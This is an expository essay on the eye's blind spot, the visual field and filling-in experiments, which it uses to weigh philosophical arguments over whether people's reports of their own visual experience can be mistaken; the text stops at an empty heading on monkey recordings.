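# The blind spot, the visual field and the reliability of visual reports

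## The eye, the visual field and the ways a visual report can be wrong

The blind spot is a region in each eye's field of vision where the eye cannot detect light. It exists because there are no light receptors where the optic nerve, which runs to the brain, leaves the eyeball. The French physicist Edme Mariotte described it in the 1660s. It is several degrees wide, yet people who shut one eye and look around report no gap in what they see.

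Philosophers and psychologists have connected the blind spot with other odd facts about vision. People say that a scene looks sharp and coloured to its edges, although their eyes register fine detail only in a small central area. They can miss large objects in plain view. Some patients lose a large part of their vision and do not notice. Some writers conclude that people are often wrong about their own visual experience. Others reply that the mistakes are about something else, such as the objects or the workings of the eye, and not about the experience itself.

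### The retina and its hole

The cornea and lens bend incoming light into an upside-down image on the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Two kinds of receptor respond to the light. Cones work in good light and let us see colour and fine detail, while rods work in dim light. Signals from both pass through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve.

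Vision scientists give sizes and positions as angles at the eye. One centimetre seen from 57 centimetres spans about one degree, and so do two centimetres seen from twice as far. Cones are packed most densely in the fovea, a small pit near the centre of the retina. Anatomists use the name for an area about 5° across, while vision researchers often mean only its innermost degree or two, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length. Using a display that slid back and forth, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found that people can tell a perfectly sharp image from a slightly coarser one there up to 94 pixels per degree, which is 94 pixels per centimetre at 57 cm. Away from the fovea, many receptors share each ganglion cell, and precision drops steeply. Anyone can check this by staring at one word on this page and trying to read a word three lines down.

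The eyes normally jump from point to point, perhaps three times a second, in movements called saccades. Each jump puts a new part of the scene on the fovea.

The blind spot comes from the way the retina is layered. In humans and other vertebrates, the ganglion cells lie between the receptors and the incoming light, so their fibres have to pass back through the retina to leave the eye. About a million fibres converge at the optic disc, leaving no room there for rods or cones. An octopus has no blind spot because its nerve fibres leave from behind the receptors.

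Ling, Silson and McIntosh (2021), in *Did you see it?*, mapped the blind spot in the right eyes of twelve people. While a camera tracked the eye, each person looked steadily at a target, moved a small flickering dot across the screen, and clicked where it vanished and where it reappeared. The computer then flashed dots near those borders, and participants reported whether they saw each one, which refined the estimates. On average, the blind spot was 6.28° across and 7.02° high, wide enough to hide a dozen full moons in a row, and its centre lay 16.0° to the outer side of the point of gaze and 2.05° below it. Widths ranged from 5.4° to 7.4°, and centres from 0.5° to 4.3° below the line of gaze. One observer took a much longer test, with ten flashes in each of 225 small cells. He reported about one flash in ten in the cells just inside the border and about nine in ten just outside it, so the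 edge is sharp.

Other measurements agree more closely on the blind spot's position than on its size. *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* (2022) puts the centre 15.8° out and 0.8° down in nine people, and the dimensions at 5.2° by 6.1°. Widths range from 2.8° to 10.2° in the earlier studies that Ling and colleagues tabulate. Part of that spread comes from method, because researchers who enlarge a circle until it just fills the blind spot will underestimate the size of an oval one.

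A reader can use these figures to work out where a dot will disappear. On a flat sheet held at 57 cm, a point 16° from the line of sight lies 57 × tan 16° ≈ 16 cm from the point of gaze. To test this, a reader can turn a sheet sideways and draw a small cross near its left edge, then a dot 1 cm wide, 16 cm to the right of the cross and 2 cm lower. With the left eye closed and the sheet held at 57 cm with the cross straight ahead, the dot should vanish when the right eye looks steadily at the cross. Based on the individual measurements of Ling and colleagues, the dot would fall wholly inside the blind spot of all twelve people they mapped.

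A dot vanishes when its distance from the eye is about 3.5 times its separation from the cross. If the two are 8 cm apart, with the dot 1 cm lower, the dot should vanish at about 28 cm. The average blind spot is wide enough to hide the centre of the dot from roughly 23 to 35 cm, and the centre reappears at shorter or longer distances.

The demonstration fails with both eyes open because the two blind spots do not overlap. The optic disc sits on the nose side of each retina, and the lens reverses the image, so each blind spot lies toward the ear, 16° to the right for the right eye and 16° to the left for the left. When light from the dot lands on the right eye's disc, it lands in the left eye on retina with a full set of receptors. This cannot be the whole reason people report no hole, because with one eye closed and the gaze fixed on a plain sheet of paper there is still "no experience of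 any gap", as Pessoa, Thompson and Noë write in *Finding out about filling-in* (1998).

### Two things called the visual field

Doctors and vision scientists use "visual field" for the range of directions in which a person can detect targets while holding the gaze still. They measure it by perimetry, in which the patient stares at a central mark and presses a button whenever a spot of light appears elsewhere. For one eye, the field reaches about 60° toward the nose, 70° up, 80° down and well past 90° on the outer side. Many textbooks put the outer edge at 90°, but Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner (2024), in *Corrections to: Peripheral vision and pattern recognition*, replaced that figure with 107° in their own much-cited review. The error comes from clinical charts. Strasburger (2020) points out in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* that a chart's outermost line shows only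 how far out people detect the particular spots the instrument presents. The measured field therefore depends on the target and the task.

Perimetry also depends on visual reports, because the person being tested presses a button when they see a light. But the experimenter knows when and where each light came on, and so can count the misses and false alarms.

The experienced visual field is supposed to be the spatial whole in which things appear to someone who sees. Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans (2024), in *Varieties of pictorial vision*, distinguish it strictly from the optics, arguing that a camera takes in a certain angle but is aware of nothing. They asked 93 people to indicate on a laptop how wide their visual field seemed, and the answers spread fairly evenly from 86° to 202°. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had remarked that his own visual field seemed about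 90° wide, less than half of what his eyes took in.

That spread is hard to interpret. The experimenters told everyone that no answer was wrong and that the optical field covers about half of the space around the head. Some people evidently reasoned their way to a number. Others asked whether they had "done it right". Koenderink and colleagues concede that the answers may not all be about the same mental object, and their method cannot show whether they are.

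Some philosophers doubt that there is any such object as an experienced visual field. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Austen Clark accepts talk of the sum of physical things seen and of the world as vision represents it, but he sees no reason to add an inner array of impressions with its own locations. On his account, perimetry measures only the physical things. For now, "experienced visual field" is best treated as a label for what people seem to be describing, which leaves open whether such a field exists.

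### The position under test

All this casts doubt on a view older than the discovery of the blind spot, that a sincere, attentive person can hardly be wrong about how things look to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) distinguishes versions of this view that differ in strength. A judgement about one's own mind is infallible if it cannot be false when one makes it, indubitable if the person who makes it cannot doubt it, and incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be false. An incorrigible judgement might still be false, even if nobody could ever prove it. Descartes thought some such judgements indubitable and apparently also infallible, and Locke and Hume followed him on infallibility. Among recent philosophers, David Chalmers defends infallibility for a narrow class of "pure" judgements about experience, and Daniel Dennett defends something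 close to incorrigibility.

Recent infallibilists rely on the intuition that one cannot be wrong about, say, being in pain, and on an argument from containment. They say the judgement "I am having an experience of red" contains the red experience, so the judgement cannot occur without it. Others hold that introspection detects a state that exists apart from the judgement, in which case a stroke or a neurosurgeon could produce either without the other. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, adds that self-guaranteeing judgements are easy to make. "I am speaking" is true whenever anyone says it aloud, but that shows no special talent for self-knowledge. A report such as "my view of this desk is clear from edge to edge" has no such guarantee.

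On a weaker position, people have a privileged but fallible view of their own experience. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a comparison that the philosopher Crispin Wright used to make a different point. Someone looking into a kaleidoscope is the obvious person to ask about the pattern. But she may be colour-blind without knowing it, and a bystander who knows how the toy works may be right that the pattern has six sides when she counts eight. On this position, the accuracy of visual reports has to be checked case by case.

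The strong position on vision still has able defenders. Andy Clark (2002), in *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, writes that if he seems to see colours all the way out, then that is how it seems, and "there is little space for error in this space of seemings". He places the mistakes in the theories people draw from their experience, such as the idea that the brain holds a complete and detailed picture of the scene.

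### What exactly is the mistake about?

The vanished dot illustrates the differences between these claims. Suppose someone with one eye closed, who has not seen the sheet before, says "There is nothing on the right side of this paper." She is wrong about the world. If she says "If there were a dot there, I'd see it," she is wrong about her visual abilities. If she says "The paper looks white all over, with no gap," the dot on the paper and the hole in her eye do not make her report false. It would be false only if her experience had a gap, or had nothing at all at that place, and she failed to notice.

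Mistakes about the world, about one's abilities and about one's experience are easy to confuse, because the same sentence can express any of them. Schwitzgebel, who argues against the belief that a wide area looks sharp at once, insists on distinguishing abilities from experience, although this makes his case harder. People are surprised by how close a playing card must come to the centre of gaze before they can name it, but he says their surprise alone shows only that they had overrated their eyesight. Clark's mistaken theories of the brain count as mistakes about the world, since the brain is part of it.

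Schwitzgebel argues that a common argument that we cannot be wrong about how things appear to us confuses two uses of the word "appears". According to that argument, when I say how things appear to me, I make no claim about how they are, and if it appears to me that something appears a certain way, then it does appear that way. But someone who says "It appears that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is giving a hedged opinion about an election and describing no experience. A person who looks at a textbook illusion and says that the top line appears longer is describing her visual experience. She knows that the lines are equal, so she is not giving even a hedged opinion about their length.

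Once the two uses are apart, "it appears to me that it appears so" comes to this: my tentative opinion is that my experience is so. And an opinion about one's experience can be false, unless some further argument shows otherwise. Take a plain cross with arms of equal length, and tell people that there may be an illusion which makes the upright look longer. Some hesitate, or change their minds. They might overlook a real illusion or, knowing the theory, report one that is not there. (The hesitation alone does not prove that anybody's final answer is false. It does make it odd to say that nobody's could be.)

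Only the descriptive use bears on whether people can be wrong about their experience. "There appears to be no gap" is true as a cautious opinion about the paper, but whether it is true as a description of experience is disputed.

### Evidence where no instrument reads experience

People are rarely told that they have described their experience wrongly, and Schwitzgebel suspects that this is why they are so confident in their descriptions. A thermometer can correct a guess about the temperature, but nothing comparable can correct a description of how a desk looks to someone. The available evidence is indirect, and each kind needs an extra assumption to support a conclusion about experience.

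One reason to doubt people's reports of their experience is that they conflict. Schwitzgebel gives an example from outside vision, a 2002 seminar in which philosophers spent a week on whether thinking has a felt character of its own beyond any mental images. At the end, seventeen said yes and eight said no. If everyone's experience is much alike, somebody in such a dispute is badly wrong, but people's experiences may differ. Schwitzgebel answers that human variation has limits, and that if some people really had 100° of clear vision and others 2°, their eyes or their scores on acuity tests should differ to match. He sees no sign that they do. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that some reports are wrong when anatomy and performance are the same, and weaker evidence when nobody has checked.

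People also change their minds. Someone describes how a scene looks, tries an exercise such as attending to one place while looking at another, then says the opposite and calls the earlier description a mistake. If the experience itself stayed the same, one of the two reports is false. If introspecting altered the experience, both reports could have been true when made. But then the person is wrong to think she had been wrong, and nobody can infer much about ordinary, unexamined seeing from what people find when they examine it. A more everyday worry is that the interviewer talked them into the new answer. Schwitzgebel's evidence here comes largely from his own conversations, and he admits to hoping that he has not browbeaten anyone.

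Forced-choice tests leave less room for persuasion. The experimenter shows a target and requires an answer from a fixed set, even if the participant feels that she is guessing. In *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* (2024), sixteen people said which of four ways a tiny letter E pointed, while the apparatus corrected the blur of their eyes. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct. Their thresholds were between 20.6 and 28.5 seconds of arc, less than a tenth of a millimetre at 57 cm. Such a test can expose people who deny seeing something and still choose correctly, or who claim a clear view and then choose at random. But it measures an ability, and to infer a participant's experience from it one has to assume, roughly, that if the E had looked sharp to her, she could have told which way it pointed. That is plausible, but a defender of her original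 report can say that the detail was there and she lost it before she answered.

The blind spot has no receptors, so nothing that a one-eyed observer reports there can come from light falling on it. But this does not show that her experience has a hole in it, or settle whether she is right when she says that the paper looks white all over. Schwitzgebel himself allows that visual experience may depend on the recent past, general knowledge and inference as well as immediate input. Clark warns against assuming that whatever is true of experience at an instant must be true of the machinery at that instant.

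## What people report at the blind spot

Mariotte looked for the blind spot because he had noticed in dissections that the optic nerve enters the human eye off centre. He wanted to know what would happen if light from an object landed on the nerve.

He fastened a small round paper to a dark wall at the height of his eye, and another about two feet to the right and slightly lower. Then he shut his left eye, kept the right one on the first paper and backed away. At about ten feet the second paper "totally disappear'd". He could still see things further out to the side, so the slant of his view was not to blame, and the least movement of the eye brought the paper back. A Monsieur Justel sent the news from Paris to London, where the *Philosophical Transactions* printed it in English in 1668 as *A New Discovery Touching Vision*. (The distance is rough. On the modern averages, a paper two feet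 out should vanish between about six and nine feet, and nine is the figure in the biographical article *Mariotte, Edme*.)

Mariotte's friends tried his blind spot demonstration, and so did his colleagues at the Paris Academy, in the king's library. The anatomist Jean Pecquet wrote back to him that "every one wonders, that no person before you hath been aware" of the effect. Some of those who tried it lost sight of a paper eight inches wide, while others lost only a smaller one. Mariotte wrote in *The Answer of Monsieur Mariotte to Monsieur Pecquet* (1670) that almost everyone loses a white circle whose width is a ninth or a tenth of its distance from the eye. That is 5.7° to 6.4°, well within the range of modern measurements.

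The astronomer Picard found a way to make a paper disappear from view even with both eyes open. He put the paper on a wall with a mark two feet to either side, stood nine feet back, and held up a finger so that it hid the left mark from his right eye and the right mark from his left eye. When he looked at his fingertip, each eye pointed at the mark on the opposite side, so the paper fell on both blind spots at once and disappeared.

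Mariotte wrongly concluded that we see with the choroid, the layer behind the retina. He believed that the retina covers the end of the nerve as it covers the rest of the eye, so people should be able to see there if the retina were the organ of sight. The choroid, however, stops at the nerve. Pecquet attributed the blind spot to the blood vessels that come out through the nerve. Mariotte replied that the vessels were far too thin to hide such a large paper, and that they would leave two small blind patches instead of the single unbroken one that people find. Everyone in the dispute accepted the reports and disagreed only about the explanation.

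### What takes the paper's place

When a paper wafer disappears in the blind spot, its place looks white against a white ground and red against a red ground. The Scottish physicist David Brewster discussed this in 1832. He reasoned that, since light has no ordinary effect on the end of the optic nerve, we should expect a dark spot on every landscape, about 15° from the point we look at, but we see none.

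According to Scientific American's *Mind the Gap* (2005), Brewster credited God with the fact that people see no gap at the blind spot, writing that the "Divine Artificer" had not left his work imperfect. He also thought the blind region picks up an impression from the retina around it, much as a dry patch of blotting paper soon draws in moisture from the wet paper around it.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described many more patterns in *Blind Spots* (1992) and elsewhere. A straight line that runs through the blind spot looks unbroken. If the centre of a yellow ring falls there, people report a solid yellow disk, and if the ring is one of many on a page, most people say the disk stands out from the other rings. When a long green line crosses a short red one inside the blind spot, most people see only the long line continue, although the short one also looks continuous when shown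 alone. So what people report at a point depends on more than the colours nearest to it.

In *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision*, Ramachandran and Gregory (1991) used a red ring 10° wide whose inner edge just overlapped the edge of the blind spot. People saw a uniform red disk. When the experimenters added several thin red rings around it, all four participants reported rings inside the blind spot too.

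Not every object appears to continue across the blind spot; a thumb moved into it from one side looks cut off at the border. But Maus and Whitney (2016), in *Motion-Dependent Filling-In of Spatiotemporal Information at the Blind Spot*, cite an earlier finding that a rim only about 0.05° wide around the blind spot makes the whole of it look uniformly bright.

These demonstrations are easy to repeat, and few people who try them dispute the basic results. But nearly all the reports come from people who know where to look and what is supposed to happen, and who are often unsure what they see because it is so far to the side.

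### Making a blind spot in the laboratory

The natural blind spot cannot be moved, resized or switched off, so Ramachandran and Gregory made one that could be. They placed a plain grey square, 1.5° on a side, in a field of twinkling dots of the same average brightness, and participants stared at a spot 6° away from the square. After a mean of 5.04 seconds, over 40 trials with four people, the square vanished and they saw twinkling dots in its place. Researchers call this an artificial scotoma, although the retina there works normally and still receives light from the square. Because the square is still on the screen, a person who says the whole screen is twinkling is mistaken.

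The experimenters then varied the display. In one version the surround was pink with twinkling black dots, and the square was grey with black dots drifting across it. The pink spread into the square first, after 2.83 seconds on average, so people briefly saw drifting dots on a pink background, a combination that was not on the screen. Twinkling dots then replaced the drifting ones at 4.05 seconds. In another version the surround was typewritten text. All four participants said that text filled the square, but none of them could read it.

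Once participants reported that the square was gone, the experimenters replaced it with one slightly to the left or right and asked which way it had moved. Participants gave 75 correct answers out of 80 and described a sensation of movement. So the position of the first square was still available to the part of vision that handles motion, even though participants could no longer see the square.

When the whole screen turned plain grey, people saw a patch of twinkling dots where the square had been, lasting 2.44 seconds on average. Ramachandran and Gregory took this as a sign that the brain had built up a representation of the twinkle inside the square, but allowed that the surround might instead have adapted in a way that induced the twinkle afterwards. *On The Filling In Of The Visual Blind Spot* (Durgin, Tripathy and Levi, 1995) cites later work that supports the second explanation, because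 the afterimage also appeared in regions that had never filled in. The paper adds that at the natural blind spot the twinkle fills in at once and leaves no aftereffect. Conclusions from the grey square may therefore not apply to the blind spot.

In *The Lingering Effects of an Artificial Blind Spot*, Morgan, McEwan and Solomon (2007) tested whether the phantom dots behave like real ones, using themselves as observers. Each stared at a field of noise with two blank disks in it and pressed a button when the disks faded. Real noise then appeared in the two places for a tenth of a second, and the observer had to choose the side with the higher contrast. Adding a little noise to both sides normally makes this easier, because it lifts both over the threshold below which nothing registers. After adaptation, the added noise helped little or not at all, as though the phantom dots had already lifted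 both sides over the threshold.

However, the phantom alone did not generally make a faint patch easier to detect, and the researchers had to assume that staring also dulled sensitivity. Much of the effect carried over when people stared with one eye and were tested with the other, so it arises in the brain. The forced choice makes this evidence partly independent of what people say they see. But the evidence concerns the phantom that appears after the noise has gone, and the blind spot leaves no such phantom.

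### The thumb test

When a cat sits behind a picket fence, we perceive a whole cat, yet nobody claims to see the parts behind the pickets. Psychologists call this amodal completion. To check whether the blind spot does anything special, Durgin and colleagues covered the same part of a picture with a thumb. If a pattern gives the same result at the blind spot as it does under a thumb, we learn little about the blind spot from it.

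Durgin and colleagues tested one of Ramachandran's best arguments. A long black bar with a small gap in it jumps between an upper and a lower position four times a second. The gap is 10° further left in the lower position, so viewers see it move diagonally. When the lower gap falls in the blind spot, they see the bar move straight up and down. Ramachandran inferred that the brain must complete the bar before it works out the motion. But Durgin and colleagues got the same vertical motion when they covered the lower gap with a grey disk or a thumb. Viewers can therefore see vertical motion without the brain completing the bar, as long as the edges of the second gap are hidden, because the first gap then has nothing to move to.

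The same explanation applies to the yellow disk seen among rings. If the inner edge of one ring falls in the blind spot, that ring has one visible contour where its neighbours have two. This difference is enough to make it stand out, whether or not the middle is filled in with colour.

When the spokes of a wheel visibly meet at the centre, people see a blob where they join. When the centre falls in the blind spot or is covered by a thumb, the spokes seem to continue to the middle, but nobody reports the blob. When the opposite arms of a cross are slightly out of line, the vertical arms look aligned across the blind spot but the horizontal ones do not. The same happens under a thumb if the cross is to the left or right of the point of gaze. If the cross is above or below it, the horizontal arms look aligned and the vertical ones do not. Durgin and colleagues conclude that early vision treats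 the blind spot as a region without information, "an 'occluded' region of vision, without an occluder".

Ramachandran objected that people literally see the completed pattern at the blind spot, but not when a thumb blocks part of it. Durgin and colleagues had granted from the start that the completed contours are "experienced" as seen. They answered that asking people whether they saw the pattern filled in is a sensible way to establish that they did, but doesn't show how or when the brain produced that experience. That seems right, but it also means that the thumb test, which deals with the structure of what people perceive, doesn't settle whether they see the completed pattern at the blind spot and not behind a thumb, which is the difference that matters for whether their reports about experience are true.

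### Counting stripes

Asking people whether a pattern looks complete invites them to say yes. Maus and Whitney instead asked about length and number. They placed half of a striped bar in the blind spot of one eye. Four participants, each tested on both eyes, judged whether this bar or one shown to the other eye looked longer. The bar looked 0.37° longer when its stripes drifted into the blind spot than when they flickered. When the stripes drifted out, it looked the same length as when they flickered, although it should have looked shorter if the participants' eyes had been following the motion.

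They also placed a striped bar across the blind spot and asked which of two bars looked more densely striped. A moving bar needed 0.321 cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree to match a flickering bar with 0.3, but a stationary bar needed 0.360. On their account, stationary stripes do not carry over into the blind spot, so people see a smooth stretch there and the whole bar looks coarser. Asking only whether the bar looked continuous would not have revealed this.

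Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, compared the blind spot with ordinary gaps. Fifty-nine people saw two drifting bars in succession and said which had more stripes. One bar was always unbroken, at 0.3 cycles per degree. The other was unbroken, ran through the blind spot, or had a stretch of the same size and position covered by a grey patch or deleted. Revina and Maus varied the stripe density of this other bar to find the point of subjective equality, where people judged the two bars equal.

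The average blind spot was 6.24° high and 10° of bar showed outside it, so an unbroken bar at 0.3 cycles per degree held 0.3 × 16.24 ≈ 4.9 cycles. Someone who counted only the visible cycles would call the bars equal when the broken bar had 4.9 cycles in 10°, or 0.49 per degree, while someone for whom the gap was completely filled in would call them equal at 0.3. The table shows the median for each kind of bar, in two groups that saw different ranges of density (one person did some of each).

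| Bar | 37 people, 0.25–0.45 | 23 people, 0.20–0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 0.299 | 0.301 |
| Through the blind spot | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| Middle behind a grey patch | 0.389 | 0.378 |
| Middle deleted, sharp edge | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| Middle deleted, soft edge | 0.379 | 0.360 |

At 0.333, the visible parts held about 3.3 cycles, and people answered as if the blind spot supplied about one and a half of the two cycles actually there. An ordinary gap supplied about one. Revina and Maus excluded data from people whose answers hardly varied with density, some of whom had never judged the broken bar to have more stripes. They excluded more data for the grey patch than for the blind spot, so the true difference between the two may be larger than the table suggests. The size of the effect did not depend on how vividly people said they could picture things.

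This is the best evidence that the blind spot is not just like an area hidden behind a thumb. But people also overcounted the stripes on the bar behind the grey patch, where nobody sees stripes. People evidently count some stripes that they only assume are there, and the extra stripes they count at the blind spot might also be assumed rather than seen.

### The argument from the blind spot

Those who use the blind spot to show that people are wrong about their own experience need something like this argument:

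1. When a person looks through one eye with a steady gaze, her vision gets no input from the region of the blind spot.
2. She attends carefully and sincerely reports that her view is continuous, with no gap.
3. Visual experience is continuous across a region only if vision gets input from that region.
4. So her experience is not continuous, and her report of it is false.

Premises 1 and 2 are about as well established as anything in the study of vision. Together they show that a person who thinks her eye takes in everything in front of it is wrong about her eye, and the amazement of Mariotte's colleagues suggests that most people do think so. But the two premises imply nothing about experience without premise 3.

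Premise 3 is hard to believe as a general principle, since people have visual dreams with their eyes shut. The phantom dots are a closer case. People saw twinkling in a place from which only steady grey light was coming, and the contrast tests give some support to their reports. If experience at a place can have a texture that the light from that place doesn't supply, it is unclear why it could not also have a colour that the light doesn't supply. None of this proves that experience extends over the blind spot. Someone could still defend a narrower premise, that this particular gap in the input produces a gap in experience, but that would assume the point in dispute.

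In its last paragraph, *Mind the Gap* describes the brain as guessing much of what the eye leaves out, and concludes that the richness of experience "is largely illusory". But if the guess is what people experience, then their experience is as rich as the guess. Ramachandran himself described it this way to the Los Angeles Times (1991): "You make a guess, and that's what you see."

On one reading of the facts, experience is filled in at the blind spot, so the white paper really does look white there and the report is true. This is the natural reading of the cases where a bar looks unbroken or a ring looks like a disk. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, reserve "perceptual filling-in" for cases where people consciously experience the missing material, and count the blind spot as one. But a definition cannot show that the blind spot is such a case. Some evidence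 comes from an experiment cited by Baek, Cha and Chong (2012), in which motion that people saw inside one eye's blind spot produced a motion aftereffect at the matching place in the other eye, though a weaker one.

Even on this reading, not every report is true. If the blind spot fills with smooth grey when the bar is striped and stationary, "there's no gap" is right but "the stripes go all the way through" is wrong. The spokes without a blob, and the text that nobody could read in the artificial scotoma, also suggest that what fills the region may be less detailed than people's descriptions of it.

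People may also have no visual experience at the blind spot and mistake this for an experience without a gap. Ramachandran and Gregory compare it to the space behind the head, where nobody notices a hole in their view or concludes that the brain has filled in the wall. On this view, "the paper looks white all over" is false, because one part of it does not look any way at all, but "I don't notice a gap" is still true. However, the space behind the head lies beyond the edge of what we see, whereas the blind spot is surrounded by things we see. People can point to the place where the dot disappeared and say that it looks white, which they do not say about the wall behind them.

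A variant goes back to Helmholtz, who, according to the classroom reading from TeachEngineering, suggested that vision might ignore the region and the scene might "collapse" around it. The two sides of the gap would then meet, so experience would be continuous, and any mistake would be about size or distance, which can be measured.

The last possibility is that once we know what the person says, what she can do and what goes on in her brain, no further fact makes it true or false that her experience is "really" white at that place. Dennett defends a similar position in his dispute over whether the brain fills anything in. If he is right, the argument's conclusion is wrong, because there is no hidden gap that the report leaves out. But we also can't defend the report in the ordinary way, as a correct description of a hidden patch of white.

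It is less clear how this view treats someone who changes her answer. Suppose she says that the stripes run through the blind spot, then looks again and says that the middle is only a blur. If only what she says determines how it looked, her second answer does not correct her first. A defender can reply that what she can do also helps determine how it looked, and that her second answer fits the stripe counts better. Her first answer would then be wrong by a public standard, without any inner picture to check it against.

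## Whether the brain fills in the gap

People often support a "no gap" report by arguing that, since the eye sends nothing from the blind spot, the brain must supply the missing patch. Dennett attacked this inference in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and again in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992). *Filling in Versus Finding Out* collects passages in which scientists and philosophers wrote that the brain "fills in" one gap or another, usually in scare quotes. Dennett thought the scare quotes hid a mistake.

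The philosopher C. L. Hardin wrote that the brain fills in blue when the surroundings of the blind spot are blue, but that when they are plaid, "we are aware of no discontinuity". Dennett noticed the change of wording. Filling in blue sounds easy, while filling in plaid would require matching every line and shade across the border. Yet people overlook their blind spots on plaid just as completely as on blue. If the brain doesn't have to fill in the plaid, there seems to be no reason for it to fill in the blue.

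Nobody believes that the brain fills the gap with pigment. The image on the retina is the last stage of vision at which anything is coloured in the way that surfaces are. But someone who sees a yellow disk where there is only a yellow ring may feel that something yellow must exist, if not on the page then in her head. Dennett jokingly named this imaginary stuff "figment", expecting that nobody would defend it once it had a name. Without figment, anyone who says that the brain fills in the gap has to explain how that differs from leaving it unfilled.

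### Three ways to store a colour

Dennett's explanation starts from a line drawing of a parrot, and from the different ways of adding colour to it.

A colour slide stores the picture in dye. The dye covers a real area of film, and red dye stands for red feathers. A bit-map has no colour in it, only a number for every point of the picture, but it still covers the area point by point. The third way is colour by numbers, as in a children's painting book, where each outlined region gets a single number. Compressed picture files work in much this way. A plain red square of 100 by 100 points takes ten thousand entries as a bit-map, but only an outline and one number when stored by region. Anything that can read the code can recover the same square from either. (Dennett did not think the brain contains literal numbers. Firing rates, or any other physical quantity that varies in the right way, could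 do the same job.)

So a region can be represented as uniformly red without anything in the representation being red or spread uniformly over an area. Dennett's principle is that we can't infer the properties of a representation from the properties of what it represents. His example was the sentence "The moon goes round the earth in an elliptical orbit," which describes smooth, unbroken motion in ten separate words.

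Dennett applied the principle to an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau (1976). When two spots of different colours flash one after the other in nearby places, people see a single spot that moves across and abruptly changes colour on the way. They can point to where the colour seemed to change. This seems paradoxical because the spot appears to take on the second colour before the second flash. One explanation is that the brain delays the experience until it has made the in-between images. Dennett replied that the brain only has to conclude, after the second flash, that one thing moved and changed colour about there, and doesn't need to make the images as well.

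The film idea relies on what Dennett called the Cartesian Theater, an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together before an inner viewer. Few scientists would say they believe in such a viewer, but Dennett thought many of them still reason as if the brain had to prepare evidence for one, even after it has drawn its conclusion from that evidence. If there is no viewer, this extra work has no purpose.

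### Ignoring an absence

Dennett holds that the brain has already classified the whole sheet as white, or plaid, and that nothing at the blind spot overturns this. A conflicting signal from some part of the sheet would make the brain revise its classification, but the lack of a signal does not conflict with it. The visual system has never had input from that part of the retina, so it has developed no process for reacting to its absence. He made the same argument about wallpaper covered in identical portraits, most of which a person never looks at directly.

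Dennett wrote that to speak of filling in at the blind spot "mistakes the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence". In other words, a brain can fail to register a hole without producing a patch to cover it. "Ignoring" is a slightly misleading word for this, because it suggests that something in the brain notices the gap and sets it aside, whereas Dennett meant that nothing notices it.

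Dennett's most important point about visual reports is that introspection shows people what their brains represent, but not the medium in which they represent it. A woman who sees a solid yellow disk can tell us that it looks yellow in the middle, but however closely she pays attention, she cannot tell us whether her brain has one label for the disk or a signal for every point of it. He cited Roger Shepard's work on people who imagined rotating a solid figure. It seemed to them that they were rotating something smoothly in their minds, but it took further experiments that measured the timing to give partial support to the idea that something in the brain behaved that way. So the woman may be right that the disk looks yellow in the middle, but if she adds that her brain has coloured it in, she is guessing about biology, on which she has no special authority.

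Pessoa and colleagues pointed out that Dennett wavers between two ideas in his positive account. Sometimes he holds that the brain has no representation of the blind region and that nothing reacts to the lack of one. At other times he holds that the brain attaches a label to the region, and so represents it. The two ideas may be compatible if one label covers the whole sheet, so that the blind region has no label of its own. But such a label still represents the blind region as white without any evidence from there, and in that limited sense the brain has filled in some information. Dennett accepted this kind of filling-in. He objected to a second step, in which the brain renders what it has already concluded.

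In an illusion called neon colour spreading, a pale pink glow seems to fill the spaces between red line segments, though the paper there is white. Dennett left open whether the brain gives the glowing region one label or spreads a value over many points of some internal map, calling this a good empirical question. He added that it would be impressive if someone showed the colour creeping slowly outwards from the lines. In 1993 he proposed a more general test, looking for effects that could occur only if the brain had represented the intermediate steps and not just the conclusion.

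### The filled-in patch and the hidden finger

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and Ramachandran replied the same year in the chapter *Filling in: Why Dennett is Wrong*. They argued that the brain fills the gap by interpolating from what surrounds it, and that the result is a visual representation. They also argued that the brain does have responses devoted to the blind spot, citing recordings from monkeys by a laboratory in Rio de Janeiro.

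The disagreement is narrower than the subtitle suggests. Ramachandran later wrote that he also did not believe in a point-by-point copy on an inner screen, and that Dennett had "brilliantly demolished" the inner theatre. By "filling in" he meant only that people literally see colours and patterns in a region that supplies no input. He thought the brain does this to make information explicit for the next stage of processing, not for an inner viewer.

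That explanation comes from Ramachandran and Hirstein's 1997 paper *Three Laws of Qualia*, which also makes an argument from how the filled-in patch looks. If a person closes her right eye and aims the blind spot of her left eye at the middle of her outstretched finger, the finger looks whole. If she holds one finger in front of another, she also takes the one behind to be whole, but she would say that she doesn't literally see the hidden part. She can easily imagine that a trickster has stuck two half-fingers on either side of the one in front. But when the centre of a yellow ring falls on her blind spot, she sees yellow there, and she can't decide that it might be pink and then see it as pink. Ramachandran and Hirstein call the filled-in patch "irrevocable" and take this to be a mark of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red.

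This describes well what people mean when they say they see one thing and merely assume another. But it is weak evidence against Dennett, because people choose neither labels nor spreads of signals, and a label could be just as hard to shake off. Ramachandran and Hirstein accept that irrevocability alone is not enough for experience, since a comatose patient's pupils may shrink in bright light without her feeling anything.

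It can also be hard to ignore the part of a shape that seems hidden behind another. Weil and Rees describe a task in which people search for a notched circle among whole circles and squares. People take longer to find the notched circle if it touches a square, so that it seems to pass behind it. They see it as a whole circle, even though they are looking for a notch.

Ramachandran and Hirstein also ask how a disk seen among rings could stand out if the brain were ignoring its middle, but the missing inner contour is enough to explain that.

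### Recordings from monkeys

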